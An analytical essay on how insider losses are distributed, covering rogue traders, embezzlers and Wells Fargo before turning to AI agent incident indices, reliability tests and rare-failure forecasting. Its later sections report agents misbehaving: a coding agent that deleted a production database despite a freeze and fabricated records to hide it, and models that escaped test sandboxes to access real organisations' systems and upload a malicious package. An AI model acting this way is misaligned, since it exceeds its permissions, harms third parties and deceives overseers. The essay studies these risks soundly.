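If a few workers did far more harm than everyone else, the number of harmful acts per person might follow a power law. People usually cite *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) for this. It compared how well a bell curve and a Pareto distribution fit the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes across 198 samples. The Pareto distribution fit better in 186 of them.

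Most of the samples measured success, such as publications or award nominations. Seventeen measured what O'Boyle and Aguinis call negative performance, and the Pareto distribution was the better fit for all 17. But these were samples of athletes, and they measured things like baseball errors, yellow cards in football and penalty minutes in ice hockey. O'Boyle and Aguinis chose sport because theft and bribery are hard to observe. That is reasonable, but errors and fouls in sport are very different from embezzlement.

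The test was also too easy to pass. Incident counts cannot fall below zero and usually cluster near it, so they rarely resemble a bell curve. Even the identical workers in the earlier example would have a lopsided distribution. A Pareto can fit such data better than a bell curve and still fit badly. In the 17 negative samples, the Pareto's average chi-square misfit was 7,975, which is enormous by the test's usual standards, while the bell curve's was about 171 billion.

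One of the study's own figures is evidence against a power law. About 66% of baseball players made fewer errors than the mean. That is close to the 63% expected in an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, and well below the about 90% expected in a Pareto distribution with an 80/20 split.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme skew might come from the measures. They argued that a fair test needs measures that reflect behaviour and combine several kinds of it. A tally of yellow cards captures only one kind of behaviour.

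Aguinis later helped revise the conclusion. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared seven distributions on 229 samples of individual output. In 75% of the samples, the best description was probably an exponential tail, either a plain exponential or a power law that an exponential eventually cuts off. Both have thinner tails than a pure power law. The researchers did not test counterproductive work behaviour, but they suggest that others apply the method to it.

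There is good evidence that some people offend more often than chance would explain, but no good evidence that the number of offences per person has a Pareto tail. The absence of such a tail is plausible, because an adviser can generate only so many disputes before losing clients or a licence, while a single dispute can cost almost any amount.

### Seniority, tenure and first offences

The fraud surveys could not show whether experienced people are more likely to offend, but the adviser records suggest that they are, slightly. Each additional year of experience raises an adviser's yearly chance of a misconduct disclosure by 0.0078 percentage points, so twenty extra years would add about 0.16 points to an average of 0.6%. Most of this effect comes from the difference between advisers with less than five years' experience and the rest. When Egan and colleagues allowed for that difference, the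 remaining trend was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the ACFE survey, by contrast, the median loss was four times as high for people with more than ten years' tenure as for those in their first year. The findings are compatible because the survey measures how much known offenders took, while the adviser study measures how often advisers offend. Together they suggest that long-serving staff cost employers more mainly because each loss is larger. The comparison is loose, though, because industry experience is different from tenure with one employer.

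Studdert reports mixed findings on whether older physicians have more claims, complaints and disciplinary actions. Chalfin and Kaplan included no one above the rank of sergeant, so their data don't cover senior commanders. None of these studies tests the survey's finding that owners and executives cause a disproportionate share of losses.

The sources conflict more sharply over first offences. In the ACFE survey, only 12% of fraudsters had a criminal history of fraud and 15% a known history of discipline for it. Among advisers, people with a record account for about a third of new misconduct. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a settled customer dispute counts as adviser misconduct but would seldom count as fraud. The visibility of records probably matters too, because an adviser's disclosures are public and follow the adviser from firm to firm, whereas a fraudster who resigns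 quietly may have no record at all.

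## Case reports of single insiders who caused very large losses

Records of whole workforces contain few losses large enough to endanger an employer. Official inquiries and court files are a better source for these losses because they describe in detail what each person did, though they cover only a handful of people. Four well-documented cases involve two traders, a city official and the head of a small bank.

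| Insider | Role | Time with employer | Length of misconduct | Loss | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson, Barings | Head of the Singapore futures subsidiary | Under 3 years in the post | 2.5 years | £827 million | 2.4 times the group's capital |
| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | Junior trader | 7.5 years | About 3 years | €4.9 billion | 16% of the bank's equity |
| Rita Crundwell, city of Dixon, Illinois | Comptroller | 42 years | 21 years | $53.7 million | $3,400 per resident |
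| Shan Hanes, Heartland Tri-State Bank | Chief executive | 30 years | 39 days | $47.1 million | 3.4 times the bank's capital |

### Two traders with hidden positions

Leeson's job was to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying futures contracts on one and selling them on the other. The two sides should have cancelled out, so Barings considered the business low-risk. But he made huge unhedged bets on Japanese shares and bonds and hid the losses in secret accounts.

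Leeson began hiding losses almost as soon as he took the post in 1992, according to the finance minister's summary of the official inquiry to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in late February 1995. If they had kept growing at the 1994 rate, they would have reached only about £285 million in those last eight weeks.

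The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) points out that Barings had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if someone had found the losses at the end of 1994. In early February, Leeson had won back everything he had lost since New Year. Then all the markets he traded in moved against him within two weeks, and a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day.

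The main control failure was that Leeson also ran the back office, which records and settles trades and should catch a trader who misreports them. Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up that role, but the bank did not act. The London office sent him money without checking his requests against any trading position. Managers there thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients, who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. They also did not question how a supposedly low-risk business could be so profitable. At one point it brought in over 60% of the revenue from Barings' derivatives business worldwide.

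Kerviel joined Société Générale in 2000 in the middle office, which supports traders and checks their results, and became a junior trader in 2005. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, traces how his hidden positions grew. They peaked at €15 million in his first year or so as a trader and at €135 million in 2006. They reached €28 billion in June 2007 and €30 billion that October, and in January 2008 he built a position of €49 billion in under three weeks. His whole desk had a limit of €125 million, and the bank's equity was about €31 billion.

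The size of his bets fits the model of steadily growing fraud much better than his losses do. At the end of 2007 his hidden trades were €1.5 billion in profit. The bank discovered the last position on January 20, 2008 and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, which left a net loss of €4.9 billion. A loss database would have contained nothing about him until that month.

Kerviel hid the positions by entering fictitious trades that seemed to offset them, then cancelling these trades before anyone asked the other party to confirm them. The inspectors found 947 such trades. The bank had no control for monitoring cancelled trades. Kerviel's desk also had no manager from mid-January to April 2007, and he approved some of his own results in March. By the end of March, he had a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

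Colleagues did raise questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs* reports 75 warnings, and *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reports 93. The inspectors concluded that control staff had mostly followed their procedures. But the staff accepted Kerviel's explanations, some of which he supported with forged emails, and rarely checked anything the procedures did not require.

Whether one person caused the whole loss is open to dispute. The inspectors found signs that a trading assistant had helped Kerviel, though independent board members had earlier concluded that he acted alone. In 2016 an appeals court in Versailles found him only partly responsible and cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million (Euronews, 2016). When Kerviel later contested his dismissal, his lawyers quoted the Versailles judges as finding that the bank's faults had played a decisive part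 in the loss. The Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for such cases, still upheld the dismissal, ruling that the bank's poor controls did not make his conduct less serious.

In a similar argument about Barings, *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'* accuses the official inquiry of passing the blame to Leeson, then 28, and a single manager at the Bank of England. Anyone who enters such a loss in a database under one employee's name is taking a side in these arguments.

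### A comptroller, a chief executive and a bank branch

Crundwell began working in Dixon's finance department in 1970, while still at school, and became comptroller in 1983. In December 1990 she opened a secret bank account in the city's name, according to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois). She moved city money through it to pay for her horse-breeding business and an expensive lifestyle. The amount she took each year rose from about $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008, an average increase of about 23% a year. The news outlet Shaw Local (2013) reported that she took more than $44 million of the total after April 2002. If the city had caught her then, more than eleven years into the scheme, it would still have avoided over 80% of the loss.

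She had sole oversight of the city's finances. She collected the mail herself so nobody else would see the account's statements, and she forged state invoices to satisfy the auditors. In budget meetings she blamed the city's lack of money on the economy and on late payments from the state. In 2011 a colleague covering for her during a long absence asked the bank for all of the city's statements and discovered the account.

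Hanes took almost as much in less than six weeks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) describes how he apparently fell for a cryptocurrency scam in which criminals win a victim's trust, show fake profits and ask for larger and larger deposits. Hanes made small cryptocurrency transactions from January 2023, some apparently with his own money. Between May 30 and July 7 he had the bank wire $47.1 million in ten transfers to a cryptocurrency wallet in his name. He then passed the money on to accounts that the scammers seem to have controlled.

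Heartland had $13.7 million of capital but borrowed about $45 million in those weeks, which covered nearly all of the transfers. The Federal Reserve Board (2024) later stated that Hanes had embezzled the money, and Banking Dive reports that he received a 24-year prison sentence. The bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $54 million.

Heartland limited each sender to $5 million in transfers a day, a limit the board lowered to $3 million on June 24, and required at least two employees to handle each transfer. Six of the ten transfers broke the limit in force at the time. Staff followed the two-person rule, but the people who approved the transfers, including the chief financial officer, all worked for Hanes. Examiners had described Hanes as a "dominant official" in 2017 and 2022, but they rated the bank's controls as adequate. They told the inspector general that such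 officials are common at small banks and not necessarily a concern.

In February 2026 the Indian lender IDFC First Bank disclosed a suspected fraud by employees at a branch in Chandigarh, involving 5.9 billion rupees in accounts linked to the Haryana state government. The bank had found that its balances did not match the account holders' figures, and it suspended four employees, according to Outlook Business' *IDFC First Bank Suspends 4 in ₹590 Cr Fraud* (2026). It paid out $64.3 million, which ORX (2026) ranked as the second-largest operational loss reported that month. Outlook Business' *Is IDFC First Bank in Trouble?* (2026) reported that the bank's shares fell by 20%, but that India's central bank saw no threat to the wider banking system.

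Investigators now allege a much larger conspiracy. *IDFC bank fraud* (IANS, 2026) reports that by June they had charged six bankers and three government servants, among others, in the Haryana case. *CBI files chargesheet against 19 accused including six IAS officers* (Bajwa, 2026) reports that in September they charged 19 people, including six senior civil servants and officers of two banks. The investigators say officials moved public money to branches where the accused bankers worked, and the group then transferred it to outsiders. If the allegations are true, the customer's staff and the bank's staff, who should have checked each other, were working together. The case would then fit the ACFE survey's finding that groups of three or more cause most of the reported losses.

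### Access and rank

In the ACFE survey, owners and executives caused far more than their share of the losses. Crundwell and Hanes fit that pattern, since both had held authority for many years. Kerviel, who had five levels of trading managers above him, does not fit it, yet his loss was by far the largest of the four.

Leeson is harder to classify. He was a young trader in a distant office of his bank, but he was also that office's general manager, and the Reserve Bank of Australia refers to fraud by "senior bank staff". Whether most of the four were senior depends on how one classifies him.

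Access explains the cases better. Each of the four could commit large amounts of the employer's money and could also falsify, hide or override the records and controls that should have exposed what they did. Dixon's mayor outranked Crundwell but did not know about her secret account.

The kind of access each person had also helps explain the size of the loss. Crundwell could take only what the city had, and the most she took in one year was $5.8 million. Hanes could borrow in the bank's name, so he could lose more than its capital. Leeson and Kerviel traded futures, which require only a small deposit, so they could build positions far larger than any sum they could have stolen.

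Personal gain did not limit these losses either. Kerviel's superiors had discussed a bonus of about €300,000 with him for 2007, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 19 Décembre 2018* (2018), and the inspectors found no sign that he had embezzled anything. The bank lost about 16,000 times that amount. Hanes seems to have sent nearly all the money to the scammers. An embezzler gains roughly what the employer loses, but a trader can lose billions of the employer's money, and a scam victim millions, while gaining almost nothing.

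Rank still matters because it is one way to get access. Hanes's staff broke the bank's limits at his request, so he did not need to deceive them with 947 fictitious trades. A two-person rule offers little protection when one of the two can fire the other. In Hanes's case, it makes little sense to ask whether access or rank was to blame.

The checks that finally worked all relied on someone the insider did not control. Kerviel's scheme was exposed when the bank called a trader at Deutsche Bank, the supposed other party to some of his trades, who said he had not dealt with Kerviel for a year. In Dixon, a colleague asked the bank for the statements, and at IDFC First Bank, the customers had their own figures. An insider's absence can also help expose a scheme. Crundwell's ended when someone else did her job, and Kerviel avoided taking holidays despite four reminders from a manager.

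Long tenure is not enough to produce a very large loss. A nun who had been principal of a Catholic school in Torrance, California, for 28 years admitted stealing about $835,000 over ten years. Like Crundwell, she had long service, authority and control over the accounts, but she took less than a sixtieth as much because the school had far less money to steal. The amount was also unremarkable for a fraud that long, since half of the frauds in the ACFE survey that lasted more than five years cost less than $1,115,000. Crundwell took only about $25,000 from another city account between 1988 and 1990, when she had already worked for Dixon for almost twenty years.

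After Kerviel's fraud, the inspectors searched for his techniques across the bank's equity, bond, currency and commodity trading worldwide. They found no other fraud of the kind, even though nobody had been checking cancelled trades. Access and weak checks therefore do more to explain how large a loss can become than to predict who will commit fraud.

### Wells Fargo and the sum of small violations

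Thousands of branch employees caused a very large loss at the American bank Wells Fargo, without any rogue trader or major embezzler. They had to meet aggressive targets for selling extra products to existing customers, and did so by opening accounts or requesting credit cards without the customers' permission.

Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016. By then it had fired about 5,300 employees over five years and identified about two million possibly unauthorised accounts. A later review raised that count to 3.5 million. The Federal Reserve restricted the bank's growth from 2018 to 2025, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

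The individual violations were tiny. The bank initially refunded about $2.6 million in fees, or roughly $490 for each employee it had fired. The 2020 settlement alone was more than a thousand times the total refund.

Small violations can add up unexpectedly. Suppose each of 100,000 employees has a 1% chance per year of committing a violation that costs $500. If they act independently, there will almost always be between 900 and 1,100 violations a year, and the total will stay close to $500,000. If a new sales target then raises everyone's chance to 20%, the total jumps to about $10 million, although each violation still costs $500.

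These losses are correlated because they share a cause. Having more employees makes total losses more predictable when they act independently, but it doesn't protect against a bad target that applies to all of them. Copies of a single AI agent could similarly share a flaw.

Even a $10 million loss would not threaten a large bank. Most of the cost to Wells Fargo came from the authorities' response to a years-long pattern of misconduct that managers had failed to stop. If 5,300 employees at 5,300 different firms had done the same things, there would have been no $3 billion settlement. The settlement averages about $566,000 per person fired, but that average does not describe what any of them did or what the bank would have saved by firing one of them sooner.

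The controls that would have stopped Leeson or Kerviel would have been little help here. No employee held a position large enough to breach a limit, and firing offenders left the targets in place for their replacements. Senior people mattered in this case too, but their role was to set the targets and keep them. A list of losses by employee would attribute nearly all the violations to junior branch staff.

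### How investigators come to write about a case

A single case can prove that a loss of a certain size is possible. In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, the typical bank expected to lose more than €194 million in one event only once in 1,000 years. Kerviel's loss was about 25 times as large. The comparison is not quite fair, because Société Générale was much bigger than the typical bank. Still, anyone imagining a worst case can learn more from his file than from a thousand routine losses. Case files also record the order of events, which loss databases mostly leave out. They show, for example, that Leeson's losses grew over two years while Kerviel's came in three days.

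But case reports cannot show how often such losses happen, because people write them only after something has gone badly wrong. American law, for example, requires an inspector general to review a bank failure when the loss to the insurance fund is above $50 million. Heartland's failure cost the fund about $54 million, so a loss 10% smaller would not have required this kind of review.

Kerviel too could easily have remained unknown if he had stopped in July 2005, when his manager noticed an unauthorised position of about €10 million and reprimanded him informally. Other traders may have hidden positions and then closed them at a profit or a small loss, and nobody knows how many. Suppose 1,000 traders hid positions and ten of them ruined their banks. Inquiries would describe only those ten, and readers might conclude that hidden positions nearly always end in disaster, even though 99% did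 not.

Selection also distorts the evidence on seniority and warning signs. Two of the four insiders here had worked for their employers for thirty years or more, but these cases, like the ACFE survey, leave out long-serving staff who never stole. The 75 or 93 missed warnings about Kerviel are also hard to judge without knowing how many similar warnings concerned honest traders. His division's trading arm had 385 people. If each of them had set off 20 false alarms, the control staff would have had 7,700 to investigate, and the warnings about Kerviel would have made up about 1% of the total.

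## Incident records and tests of AI agents

No loss database for AI agents compares with the banks'. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts toward a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction, such as one that handles refund requests or writes and runs code. Most agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The public record consists mainly of tests, news reports, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures. The tests mostly measure how often something goes wrong, and the other sources seldom establish what the harm cost.

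Insurers may already hold some of the missing data in their records of other kinds of claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. If an agent deletes a client's database, the claim is probably recorded as an ordinary cyber or professional liability claim. They want insurers to pool their records, as malpractice insurers did for anaesthesia. They concede that until then the true rate of agent failure inside businesses is unknown, because companies have little reason to publicise failures.

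### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues tried to develop an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, both covering 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series. One counts reports in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection that depends heavily on news coverage, and another counts lawsuits. The other two come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about matters such as banned accounts and content reported to child-protection authorities. The usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which has double weight. Before averaging, the researchers divided each series by its 2023 value, so an index of 3 means that the series average three times their 2023 levels.

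By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 and the usage index was 19.3, after growing by roughly 100% and 350% a year, respectively. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. The researchers also compared some of the series in pairs.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Incidents per unit of use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full indices, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% of the starting level |
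| Public incident reports and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

Only the last row compares a company's incidents with use of the same company's product, and it shows by far the smallest improvement. Its ratio of incidents to use fell by about 12% in a year, while the full indices imply a fall of about 56% a year. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some progress. But the two middle rows have a worse problem, because they divide incidents that mostly involve consumers by business spending. That ratio can fall just because businesses are adopting AI faster than consumers. The full indices are less affected by this problem, since most of the usage index measures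 consumer use.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is decent evidence that no single source drives the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias that several sources share. The researchers suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest. That would lower the ratio even if the technology hadn't improved.

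They also note that the indices have only three annual data points and that several series lack figures for 2023. The incidents also differ in kind. A banned account may represent harm that the company prevented, and the lawsuits include copyright disputes such as the Toronto Star's case against OpenAI. The report elsewhere cites about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone, whereas the index uses 173 suits over three years. The definitions probably differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much the count depends on them. A firm can learn very little from this index about how often its coding agent will delete something important.

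The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the analysis and whose business is insuring AI. His co-authors include employees of the insurers Generali and QBE, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. The company benefits from both findings, because a falling incident rate makes agents look insurable and rising maximum losses make insurance look necessary. To its credit, the report sets out the case against its own indices at length and states that the ratio gives no information about the distribution of losses.

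### Are the largest losses growing?

A handful of examples suggest that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that recent wrongful death suits over chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

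The largest known loss would tend to rise as incidents accumulate, even if AI were no more dangerous than before. If losses have a Pareto tail with an index of 1, four times as many incidents typically produce a largest loss four times as big. The increase from a discounted air fare to tens of millions of dollars is much greater. Still, a few selected cases can't establish a trend, and a claim in a lawsuit is not a proven loss. These cases also involve systems that gave people bad information, rather than agents that acted on their own. A closer example is a coding agent from the software company Replit, which deleted a production database after being told to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover it up.

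If the mean loss per incident has risen more than fivefold, losses per unit of use have risen despite the 80% fall in the incident rate. A single large loss can cause this. Suppose a firm's agents cause 100 incidents in a year at $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total. The next year, with the same amount of use, they cause only 20 incidents, but one of them costs $1 million. The loss rate has risen about tenfold even though the incident rate has fallen by 80%.

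Trout and colleagues also worry about correlated losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of firms at once. They warn that losses from agents "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the worst cases. This is a prediction, as too few losses have been priced so far to estimate a tail index.

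### How tests score severity

Tests of agents can record every run, including uneventful ones, so they avoid some of the selection problems of incident reports. But most tests measure the share of tasks an agent completes, so a formatting error and a deleted database count as the same failure.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and on simulated airline customer service. In the airline test, another language model read each transcript and looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a booking changed without permission. It rated each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

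1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of the worst violation in those tasks).

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. But the overall reliability score, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way twice, improved only slightly over two years of releases.

The researchers keep safety out of that overall score because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon". Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a respectable average. This is a sensible choice, but the safety score is also an average, and its weights understate the differences in severity. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and another commits a severe one in 1%. Both score 0.99. If a minor violation costs $25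 and a severe one costs $1 million, the first agent loses an average of $1 per task and the second loses $10,000. Readers could tell from the separate figures for frequency and severity that the agents differ, but not by how much, since the heaviest weight is only four times the lightest. This narrow range of weights has much the same effect as clipping the largest frauds in the ACFE survey.

The test is also small. The researchers discarded faulty tasks and ran the remaining 26 airline tasks five times each. Even if those 130 runs were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate of such violations could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. An agent that handled a million requests a year for an airline could therefore commit thousands of severe violations despite committing none in the test.

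Other tests report only a frequency, such as the share of runs in which an agent breaks the rules of the test. Suppose one model breaks them in 1% of runs and another in 5%. A buyer should care about that difference, but the first model would still do more damage per run on average if its average violation were more than five times as harmful as the second's.

Such rates are also likely to be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search transcripts for actions that break a test's rules, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its review of past tests. Some of the cheating NIST counts is finding test answers in places the agent should not have looked, which would cost an employer little. But in cybersecurity, going outside the permitted scope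 can mean attacking someone else's computer. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that the consequences could grow with the models' abilities even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

### Asking a model what it would do

A simpler way to test a language model is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers don't reliably predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. A questionnaire gives a short description and a few options, and often states the morally important facts. A working agent has to find those facts in emails and files, can combine many small actions into a harmful one, and responds to what happened earlier. They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests when acting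 as agents.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's point about rare failures is secondary to their main argument, but it matters more here. A brief description fits a vast number of real situations, and the catastrophic ones may be a tiny fraction of them. To answer accurately, a model would have to imagine a representative sample of those situations and predict its own behaviour in each, which they doubt current models can do. They also reject the comparison with a car. Engineers can judge a car from a few tests because it behaves similarly on most roads, but an agent's behaviour may change sharply from one situation to the next.

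They recommend testing agents in realistic environments instead. This should give more accurate results for the situations tested, but realistic tests are slow and expensive, so testers can run fewer of them. The tests would probably also miss a one-in-a-million failure.

### Forecasting the worst response

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to compensate for the shortage of runs. A model's responses vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. They call the chance of a harmful response to a given query its elicitation probability. Measuring this probability, which is possible even when it is very small, gives more information about each query than recording a pass or fail.

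1. Take a sample of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, either by sampling many responses or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
4. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The highest of 1,000 counts as a 1-in-1,000 query.
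5. Fit a straight line through the ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect the line to continue.
6. Extend the line to the required rarity, such as 1 in 100,000 for a deployment with 100,000 queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful response, and the 1-in-1,000 query has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithms are −6 and −4, so the factor is two-thirds.

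| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

In this invented example, a test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But a million queries would probably include at least one that produced a harmful response about once in every 15 tries.

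To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a log scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, so the errors were also very uneven.

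The researchers compared their method, which was fitted to the top ten test queries, with a lognormal model fitted to all of them. The lognormal model was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. The gap was even wider when they forecast how many queries would exceed a given danger level. Their method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the lognormal by a factor of at least 2,000. As with bank losses, the choice of curve matters most where there are few or no data.

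They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across a whole deployment, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

In a further experiment, they asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different background instructions. The average error in the forecast probability was five percentage points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise this kind of questionnaire, so a good forecast of the answers may not be a good forecast of what an agent would do.

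The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or people start using a model for something new. It forecasts how likely a harmful response is but does not estimate the damage.

### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

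Later work has made the probabilities easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that trying each request only once can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the first try. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

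Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers altered each model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They sampled from that version and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

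Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, come closer to measuring severity. They estimate the chance that a response exceeds a given level of badness, just as one might estimate the chance that a loss exceeds $1 million. They find the worst responses in a first batch, generate more prompts similar to the ones that caused them, and repeat this in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst one in a thousand. As few as 200 trials can be enough for an estimate, and the method works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

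So far they have applied it to extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power but do limited harm. Because the prompts are artificial, the resulting probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict what users will experience. Eshra and colleagues point out that OpenAI's simulations use realistic conversations but cannot measure very rare behaviour precisely. For now, firms lack a precise estimate of how often rare failures will occur in real use, and neither method estimates how much a failure would cost them.

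### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. TechSpot reports that the incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, and that in one incident Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

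By September Anthropic had identified a fourth incident. In one of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases that were similarly severe or worse.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If all six counted as severe violations under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, the safety score would be 0.99996. A test with 130 runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Yet the six runs led to unauthorised access at three organisations, and Anthropic found them only when it searched for them.

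The rate of one in 23,500 is also an average over uneven risks. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The risk was presumably close to zero in a properly sealed test and must have been higher than the average in a misconfigured one. Agents in ordinary use often have internet access, which would make the average too low for them, but the tested models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get, which would make it too high. Jones and colleagues' method would not have resolved this, because a forecast from sealed tests relies on the real conditions being sealed too.

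Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

Anthropic changed its judgement of its own four incidents. In July it called the first three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as Forkast reports, meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the model's goals or behaviour. In September it judged the behaviour itself to be misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment. The distinction affects estimates of future losses because engineers can remove the risk from a stray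 internet connection by closing it, but a tendency to disregard warning signs will be present wherever customers use the same model.

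## Whether average employee losses are a fair benchmark for AI agents

Several writers compare AI agents with employees who might make mistakes or behave dishonestly. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, a security term for people who could do damage from inside an organisation. His reason is that "any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes" or come under an attacker's control. He does not assume that the models are malicious. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella repeated the comparison in Sydney in November and said that every agent, like every employee, needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

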